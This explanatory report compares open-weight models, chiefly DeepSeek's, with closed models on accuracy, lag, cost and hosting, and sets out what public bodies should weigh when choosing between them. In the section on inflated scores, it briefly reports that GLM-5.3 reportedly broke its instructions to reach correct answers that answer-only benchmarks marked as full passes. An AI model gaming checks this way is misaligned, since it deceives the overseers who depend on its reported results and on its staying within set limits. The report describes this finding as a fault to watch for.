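# Have open-weight models such as DeepSeek caught up with proprietary AI in accuracy, and what should public bodies do about it?

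## What open-weight models, self-hosting and an accuracy gap are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A proprietary, or closed, model runs only on computers operated by its developer or a licensed cloud company, and customers use it over the internet. Both kinds can summarise documents, answer questions and write computer code, and a public body might use either to sort its post or condense a case file. The most accurate models available to the public in December 2026 are closed. Some open-weight models come close to them on some tests, and the best known of these are made by DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China.

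### Weights, open source and licences

A language model is a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of small processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. A model's size is usually measured by its count of parameters, the learned numbers, nearly all of which are weights. Large models have hundreds of billions. Training produces a very big file containing these numbers. Anyone with this file and the software that lays out the network can run the model without further contact with its developer.

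Most such models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild the program, whereas a file of weights is more like the finished program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with that information about the data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the chip company Nvidia as a halfway case, because it releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

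A public body can test an open-weight model as much as it likes, train it further on its own documents and keep it for as long as it wants. But it usually cannot find out what data the model was trained on, so it cannot check that data for personal records, copyrighted books or questions from a test on which the model scored well.

The weights also come with a licence. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Other developers add conditions. According to Lambert, the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold to sign a separate agreement before they offer its Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, requires a security review for firms above $10 billion. Courts have not tested many of these terms. The terms can also change between versions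 of a model, so legal clearance for one release does not cover the next.

### Tokens, reasoning models and mixtures of experts

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is about 1,000 tokens. Developers charge by the million tokens, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives that model's prices as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

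A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that this method brings large gains in mathematics, programming and science but requires more computing each time someone uses the model. The customer pays for the tokens in these steps as well as those in the answer, and a one-word answer such as "eligible" may require thousands of them. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost very different amounts per answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's technical report on an earlier model, lists as a weakness that the model typically needed more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce output of the same quality. Many models also let the user choose how long the model reasons (Kimi K3.1 Pro has three settings), so one model can have several scores and costs.

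Most of the large open models discussed below are mixtures of experts. The developer divides much of the network into many smaller parts, called "experts", and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token it reads and 16 billion, about 3% of the total, for each token it writes. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, counts another 196 billion parameters in a separate memory component. The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation a token takes, and so how fast and cheaply the model runs. But the next token may use different experts, so the computer has to store them all. A low active count therefore doesn't mean that the model will run on a desktop machine.

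### Where an open model runs, and who sees the data

The simplest way to use DeepSeek's models is through DeepSeek's own website, app or API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Every document in a request then goes to computers that DeepSeek controls. The company's terms and the law that binds it determine what it may do with the text. For confidentiality, this is the same as using a closed model through its maker's service, even though DeepSeek's weights are public.

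The developer also decides which model answers a request. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September, it announced that from 14 September all requests addressed to V4-Pro, until then its flagship, would go to the new model. DeepSeek considers V4.1-Flash the better model, and it may be. But an office that had spent the summer testing V4-Pro on its own files would have had four days' notice before its requests went to a model it had not tested.

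Because the weights are public, other companies can offer the same model from their own data centres. The OECD's introduction to the subject, *AI openness*, distinguishes the developers who train models from the providers who host them, and some firms only host. NVIDIA, for example, serves a version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash under its own terms of service. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of a single host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The hosting company receives the documents, and DeepSeek does not unless the host passes them on. A public body can look for a host in its own country, under a law and a contract that it knows. It can also change hosts without changing models, which helps when a developer runs short of computing capacity. This happened to Moonshot in July 2026, when it stopped taking new subscriptions three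 days after unveiling Kimi K3, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

Self-hosting means running the model on computers that the user owns or exclusively controls, including rented servers that nobody else shares. Documents given to the model then stay with the organisation and any contractor who maintains its machines. DeepSeek's download page for V4.1-Flash shows two commands, one to install the software and one to start the model. Providing the hardware and maintaining the system are harder. Mozilla published a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, and 24% named maintenance and updates. A self-hosting body decides when the model changes, and it has to find and fix faults itself.

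### DeepSeek's releases and their rivals

DeepSeek became widely known with R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025. R1 was a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. According to *LLMs4All*, DeepSeek first trained the model on worked examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, until the model had learned behaviours such as checking and correcting its own work. A January 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, rated R1 as a rival to o1, then a leading reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, at a thirtieth of the cost. Cloutier and colleagues maintain that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but they consider the open models of summer 2026 capable of much of the programming that customers pay closed developers for.

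V3.2 followed on 1 December 2025. DeepSeek's researchers reported that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests, but acknowledged that it had less world knowledge than the leading closed models and did worse on complex tasks. A preview of V4 came out on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and the smaller Flash, which had 284 billion parameters. By August, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, further training had raised Flash's scores above Pro's on independent tests.

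DeepSeek's release list (2026) dates the first V4.1-Flash to 10 September and an improved version, labelled 1017, to 17 October. Brand and Lambert (2026) confirm in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the October version has 552 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and carries the MIT licence. It is nearly twice the size of the model called "Flash" in April, so a procurement document should give the full version label.

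The most accurate open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, not a DeepSeek model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had been released two days earlier, was the most accurate American one. The other main open developers include Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo) in China, and Nvidia (Nemotron) and the start-up Reflection (Beam) in the United States. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate closed model in Raschka's comparison, and its main closed competitors are OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4 series. All three companies are American.

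### Three ways to state the gap

Accuracy here means the share of tasks a model gets right on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or jobs with a way to check the results. Several organisations combine many benchmarks into one index. The gap between open and closed models can then be the difference in their scores on a given date, the lag in months since a closed model first reached the open model's current score, or the difference in price between models with the same score.

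The size of a gap in points depends on the scale used. In September 2026, Mozilla's headline figure was a three-point gap between the best open model and the closed leader, but Mozilla showed a five-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined scale. On a third scale, Raschka's figures for December are 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 31 points, which he also expresses as a lag of 93 days. Price differences also have to be read alongside differences in score. The open model in Mozilla's three-point comparison was 40% cheaper but also less accurate, and the comparison leaves out what the extra errors cost.

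The three measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a council tests an open model on two jobs, with 100 items for each.

| | Sorting letters by department | Checking benefit claims against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model today | 90 right | 70 right |
| Open model today | 87 right | 45 right |
| Gap in points | 3 | 25 |
| First closed model to reach the open model's score | 14 months ago | 2 months ago |
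| Open model, price per 1,000 items | $6 | $20 |
| Cheapest closed model with the same score, price per 1,000 items | $4 | $50 |

For letters, the open model scores almost as well as the best closed model, but it is more than a year behind in time and costs 50% more than an equally accurate closed model. The time gap is long because closed models had been improving slowly on this task, so a few points took them many months. The open model costs more because it writes long chains of reasoning, which the council pays for. For benefit claims, the open model is far behind in points because a new closed model has just scored much higher. It is only two months behind in time, and it is much cheaper than a closed model that does equally badly.

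How the council should act on these numbers depends on the job. For the letters, a three-point gap means 13 errors per 100 instead of 10, or 300 more misdirected letters in 10,000, which may or may not be tolerable. For the claims, the price hardly matters yet, because a model that gets 45 of 100 right is no use at $20 or $50. The two-month lag is a reason to test again soon, though it does not guarantee that an open model will score 70 two months later.

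The gap between real models varies as much from task to task. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* gives DeepSeek's own scores for the September version. In these, it scored 74.2 on a software engineering test, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, against Claude's 56.3.

### Why public bodies care

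Confidentiality is the most obvious reason for a government to accept a somewhat less accurate model that it can host itself. Laws often limit who may receive tax files, medical notes and police records, and the OECD says organisations in fields such as healthcare and national security may judge their data too sensitive to share with a third party. Cost is another reason, although self-hosting replaces per-token fees with machines that cost money even when idle.

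Open weights change dependence on foreign suppliers but do not remove it. The leading closed models are American, and the most-used open models are mainly Chinese. Mozilla found that open-weight models took eight of the top ten places by volume in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Both governments have begun to intervene. Brand and Lambert report a US order that restricts DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese proposal to make developers seek approval before they share frontier models abroad, with automatic approval foreseen for open-source technology. Under the Chinese proposal, a copy that a ministry had already downloaded would keep running, but the ministry could lose access to the next version.

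## Measuring how many months open models trail

Anyone with model release dates and scores on an index that combines many benchmarks can calculate an open model's lag. It is the number of days from the release of the first closed model that scored as high or higher to the day the open model's weights became public. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) expresses this as gap = D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score.

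### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo

Raschka made this calculation with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scores 337 on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases one, and will reach 124 days on 3 January 2027 if nobody does so before then.

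A model therefore has a fixed lag at release and a current lag that changes over time. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the two already differ by a month. The lag at release is the better guide to how fast open developers are catching up. An office choosing a model today needs the current lag, and it should check which lag a headline uses.

Amazon's Ergo scores 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June, 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. In early December, a public body that wasn't allowed to use Chinese models was therefore about six months behind the closed developers, while one that could use Kimi was three months behind. For older models, Raschka gives lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These lags show no steady trend.

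Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 doesn't affect these lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind if Fable 5.2 had scored 400, because its lag is counted from Fable 5.1. By yaroslavvb's count, the best open model was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, although it scored 51 on another index and the best closed model scored 60.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, calls this kind of lag backward-looking because it measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. The forward-looking lag is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which can only be forecast until it happens.

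The measured lag also depends on which dates are counted. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to release the weights on 27 July. Raschka's figure of 95 days is consistent with counting to 27 July. Counting to the announcement would give 84 days, although nobody outside Moonshot could have hosted the model yet. For closed models, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first a week after its launch but noted that it was unavailable at the time. The best closed model available to customers scored four points lower. Raschka's count for Ergo starts on the day Fable 5 first came out, but would start later under a rule that required continuous availability.

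### Why raw index scores don't compare across time

Artificial Analysis' best-known index, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of test results. The company replaces tests as models master them, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the index in 2026 alone. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch on 9 June, 60 on a new version a week later, and 50 on the September version, because the tests had become harder. An official who compared an open model's September score with Fable 5's launch score would overstate the gap by about 15 points.

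Raschka avoided this by using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory is a statistical method used in educational testing, where pupils often sit different papers and examiners still need to compare them. It estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each task together. In its simplest form, the chance p that a model solves a task is

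p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has 88%. One unit below, the chance is 27%.

An invented example shows how the method compares two models that have never taken the same test. Model A scored 50% on an old test, and model C scored 50% on a new one. Model B took both, scoring 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. B's ability is therefore one unit above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, so C is two units more able than A. The formula also predicts that A would score about 12% on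 the new test and C about 88% on the old one.

With real scores, no set of abilities and difficulties fits everything exactly, so a computer searches for the set that comes closest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it treats a whole benchmark as the unit:

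score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is a slope that depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects for lucky guesses, so 25% correct on a test with four options per question counts as zero.

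The fit determines only the distances between models, so Epoch AI had to choose the numbers on the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The difference in accuracy that a point represents depends on the benchmark. Suppose two models are 8 points apart, and a benchmark's slope makes 8 points equal to one unit in the formula. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 73%. On an easier benchmark with the same slope, where the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one scores 98%. The same gap in ability may therefore matter a great deal for a hard task such as checking benefit claims, but hardly at all for an easy one such as sorting letters.

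The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and say plainly that it is untrue. In their results, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A lag calculated from the index is therefore an average over many kinds of work.

### Epoch AI's averages

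Raschka's figures describe single models. In October 2025, Epoch AI published an average for the period since January 2023, which showed the best open models trailing the best closed ones by 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (interval 0 to 14). The gap sometimes closed completely. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

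A second analysis covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11).

"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. The researchers drew random samples from their benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each sample. They counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

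The two analyses are weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind, because four months lies well inside the interval around the October estimate and Epoch AI changed its averaging procedure between the two analyses.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This average compares countries, so it leaves out American open models such as Llama, which the other averages count, and includes Chinese models whose weights are not public.

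### Eight points and four months

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before reasoning models. At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points should take almost seven months, but the reported lag is four months. The allowance for ties explains about two months of that three-month difference, since the stricter count gives a lag of six months.

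Much of what remains arises because the frontier stands still until a developer releases a better model, then jumps. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for about a year, and no model since has held it for much more than three months. The table applies Raschka's rule, without allowance for ties, to the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap in points | Lag in days |
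|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 7.6 | 155 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 10.7 | 156 |
| 26 July | GLM-5.2 (152.0) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 10.5 | 250 |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 144 |

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the gap grew by three points but the lag grew by only one day. Over the next three months the gap hardly changed, while the lag grew to more than eight months. GLM-5.2 became the best open model in June, but its one-point gain was too small to beat another closed model's record, so the lag was still counted from the same day in November 2025. Both figures then fell by roughly half when Kimi K3's weights came out.

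The jumps also shorten the lag directly. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the best closed score from 150.3 to 153.1. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, so its lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro, even though that model scored two points higher. If the best closed score had risen smoothly along Epoch AI's trend line, it would have passed 151.0 at the end of August, and the lag would have been 11 weeks longer.

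The gap in points shows roughly how much general ability an office gives up by choosing the open model today. The lag in months is useful to an office that remembers what closed models could do for it some months ago. If its caseworkers were content with the summaries Gemini 3 Pro wrote in November 2025, an open model that has since matched Gemini 3 Pro on the index is worth testing for that job, even if the best closed models are now much better.

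### How much the lag depends on the index

DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out on 24 April 2026. Using the version of the Intelligence Index he then relied on, yaroslavvb found it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag he has recorded. On the ECI, V4-Pro scores 149.2. GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 7 August 2025, so V4-Pro trails by 260 days, or eight and a half months.

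This difference is more likely to come from the indices' different tests than from chance. Epoch AI gives V4-Pro's score a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2. If the closed models' scores are taken as exact, the lag would be 157 days at the top of that range and 318 at the bottom. Even the shorter figure is more than twice yaroslavvb's. The Intelligence Index of that summer gave more than half its weight to programming and to multi-step tasks using software tools, while the ECI draws on a wider and older collection of tests.

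The disagreement is smaller for Kimi K3. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release, compared with 144 days on the ECI. The interval for its ECI score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of 95 to 228 days, so uncertainty in the score alone could explain the difference. A small error in the score can change the lag by months because it can change which closed release the lag is counted from.

Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the May 2026 data and 161.7 in the September data, a difference equal to two months of progress at the recent pace. Anyone calculating a lag should therefore take both models' scores from the same edition. A briefing that gives a lag should name the index and the date, and say whether ties count.

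### Benchmarks of one period and unreleased models

Cloutier and colleagues object to drawing a single line through several years of scores. Benchmarks are designed to distinguish between the models of their time. Developers then work on those tasks until nearly every new model does well, and the benchmark stops being informative. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras. They use school mathematics and short programs for the first, competition mathematics and expert questions for the second, and long programming and research jobs for the present one.

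In their account, the gap opens when a closed developer introduces a new kind of model and closes as others learn to copy it. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after eight and a half months. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before.

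Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which closed model one picks to start each era. The rule also measures how long open models take to match the first strong closed model of an era, while closed developers keep releasing new ones. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The halving can therefore be real even if the best open model is no closer to the best closed model of the day.

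The objection also partly applies to the merged indices. Their formula can link old benchmarks to new ones only through models that have been tested on both. Ho and colleagues think their own estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are probably too high, because few models have done well on those benchmarks so far. The scores of the latest models, which matter most for a purchase, depend partly on these benchmarks.

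All these lags are measured from public release, but closed developers finish their models earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They estimate a gap of 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. Some models are never released. The lag between what closed and open developers can build may therefore be some months longer than Raschka's figures, although open developers also need time between training and release. This matters little for purchases, because a public body can't buy an unreleased model, but it matters more to a security agency that wants to know what the leading companies can already do.

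Public benchmarks may also understate the lag, which affects buyers directly. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, so its average estimate of four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A US government estimate is eight months.

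## Checking developers' scores against independent tests

The US government's estimate of an eight-month lag comes from evaluating one model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's own results for the same model implied a lag of about two months. The estimates could differ this much without either side reporting a false number, because they mostly chose different tests and V4-Pro does much better on some kinds of test than on others.

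### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026, it tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026).

Seven of the nine benchmarks are public. The other two are held-out benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions private so that developers are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench. The model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The other is a non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples.

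CAISI committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4-Pro did well. It ran the model on rented servers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It also repeated DeepSeek's own test on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result. Without this check, a reader could have blamed low scores elsewhere on a faulty installation.

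Across all five fields, V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On DeepSeek's figures, V4-Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The table gives CAISI's scores on seven of the nine benchmarks, leaving out two mathematics competitions on which all three models scored at least 94%.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
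|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Harder science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
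| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and by 34 points on PortBench, a held-out one. An agency that had seen only the first result would have thought the two models nearly equal at programming.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. The widest gap in the table, 39 points, is on the cybersecurity challenges, which are public. CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score there from a sample of the tasks, so it is less certain than the others. DeepSeek's technical report did not include that benchmark. DeepSeek's claim holds up well in science and mathematics, where V4-Pro averages 91% across CAISI's five benchmarks, compared with 89% for Opus 4.6 and 94% for GPT-5.5.

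### What the ability scores mean for routine and hard work

CAISI also combined its results into one ability score per model, using the simplest form of item response theory. V4-Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260. A small closed model, GPT-5.4 mini, scores 749, and its margin of error overlaps with V4-Pro's.

On this scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4-Pro, or 2.3 steps of 200. Its odds are therefore higher by a factor of

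3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, which is a chance of 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. If V4-Pro solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 and GPT-5.5's are 9 × 12.5 = 112.5, which is a chance of about 99%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| V4-Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | V4-Pro's failures per 1,000 tasks | GPT-5.5's failures per 1,000 tasks |
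|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | 100 | 9 |
| 50% | 93% | 500 | 74 |
| 10% | 58% | 900 | 419 |

For work that V4-Pro gets right 99% of the time, choosing the closed model would avoid nine errors per 1,000 tasks. A public body might accept those errors in return for keeping its documents on its own premises. If V4-Pro is right only 90% of the time, the choice depends on whether anyone checks the output. A clerk who already checks every letter would have to correct 100 per 1,000 with V4-Pro, instead of nine with the closed model. If nobody checks, about eleven times as many wrong letters reach the public. For hard work, the open model may be no use at all where the closed one is at least a helpful assistant.

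These figures apply to tasks of equal difficulty, which are rare in real work. If half of an office's files are easy and V4-Pro gets 95% of them right, and the other half are hard and it gets 5% right, its overall rate is 50%. GPT-5.5 would get nearly all the easy files right and 40% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 70% rather than the 93% the formula predicts. CAISI's scores show the same effect. On ARC-AGI-2, the odds for scores of 46% and 79% differ by a factor of 4.4. The factor is above 12.5 only on OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 answered everything correctly. An office that knows V4-Pro's success rate on its mixed files therefore can't use the formula to predict GPT-5.5's rate, and has to test both models.

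### How a published score can come out too high

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, where the questions and answers of public benchmarks also appear. If copies of them get into the training data, which is called contamination, the model can recall answers that it could not have worked out. Contamination can happen by accident, because a filter that removes exact copies will miss a translation or a forum post that discusses the solution.

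Memorised answers are especially likely to inflate scores on SWE-Bench Verified. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the benchmark consists of 489 real faults from 12 popular software projects on the website GitHub. Programmers repaired those faults in public, so a model may have been trained on the repairs. A model that would otherwise score 60% will score 68% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest (20% + 0.6 × 80%).

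A developer can also raise a score without leaked questions, by training the model on many tasks of the same type. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to a school teaching to the SAT, the American college entrance test. Keeping questions private prevents memorising but protects less against this kind of practice, because the format of a private test is often known.

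One way to check for memorised knowledge is to repeat a test with newer material. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old and much discussed online, and its sequel, which came out this year (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best models did reasonably well at the sequel too, so their results on the original can't have come only from what they had read about it.

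Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a new model trails its rival by three points on average, and the gap varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of five points. Its developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the ten results that compare best with the rival's. On those ten, the model will come out about one point ahead on average. Any outsider who repeats the ten tests will confirm the published scores, because they are all accurate.

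Zhipu's launch of GLM-5.3 in August shows why the full list of benchmark results matters. The company reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. But GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

Test conditions can change a score as much as a new release does. When CAISI tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Zhipu that specifies how to lay out answers to mathematics problems. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. An office that writes its own prompts may not get the published accuracy, and a comparison is unfair if only one of the models was tested with its developer's prompt.

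How a model reaches its answers also matters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GLM-5.3 violated instructions while reaching correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full marks despite such violations, but a public body that has told a model not to open certain files would consider them a serious fault.

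An independent tester doesn't guarantee a good test either. In October, Epoch AI reported on its reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

### Private tests against public ones

The broadest evidence that published scores overstate how well open models perform comes from the 17-benchmark analysis, which found that they lag closed models by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The analysis divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open model passing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The eight private and nine public benchmarks produced about 110 such lags.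 On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Leaked questions and practice on public tests would explain the difference, but so would differences in the tasks or in how the models were hosted. All the benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests were private, so the kind of task may account for part of what looks like an effect of secrecy. Testers who want to keep their questions from Chinese developers often run open models through other hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

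Private tests are also not fully secret from the developers of closed models. A tester can run an open model on its own machines, but has to send the questions for a closed model to the developer's computers. CAISI notes that outside parties may have seen the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, another of the private benchmarks. If this raised closed models' scores, open models' lag on private tests would look longer than it is. Leaks and practice therefore probably account for less than the full difference of about four months.

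The difference was already visible in 2025. On the private test in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open model had matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 11 months, whereas Cloutier and colleagues put the lag at eight and a half months.

### Objections to CAISI's method

The US Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has a stake in the outcome of its evaluations. When NIST announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was "clear that American AI dominates". A reader in another country may reasonably wonder whether the department would publish a result that favoured DeepSeek.

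The design of the V4-Pro evaluation reduces some of this doubt. CAISI fixed the benchmarks in advance, and most of them are public, so others can repeat those tests. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4-Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on most benchmarks. Epoch AI's index also puts V4-Pro level with GPT-5.

The mix of tests is a more serious problem. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where V4-Pro is weak, make up two fifths of the overall result. Committing to the benchmarks in advance stops a tester from picking results afterwards, but it doesn't make the mix right for every buyer. The lag would have been shorter with more weight on science and mathematics.

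Test conditions may also put open models at a disadvantage. CAISI limits the number of tokens a model can use on each programming or security task, which could stop a wordy model such as DeepSeek's V3.2 before it finishes. CAISI says it controls these limits across its benchmarks to keep the models comparable. In the cybersecurity tests reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), open models matched the same closed models with a limit of 50 million tokens per task as with 2.5 million. But the institute says it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

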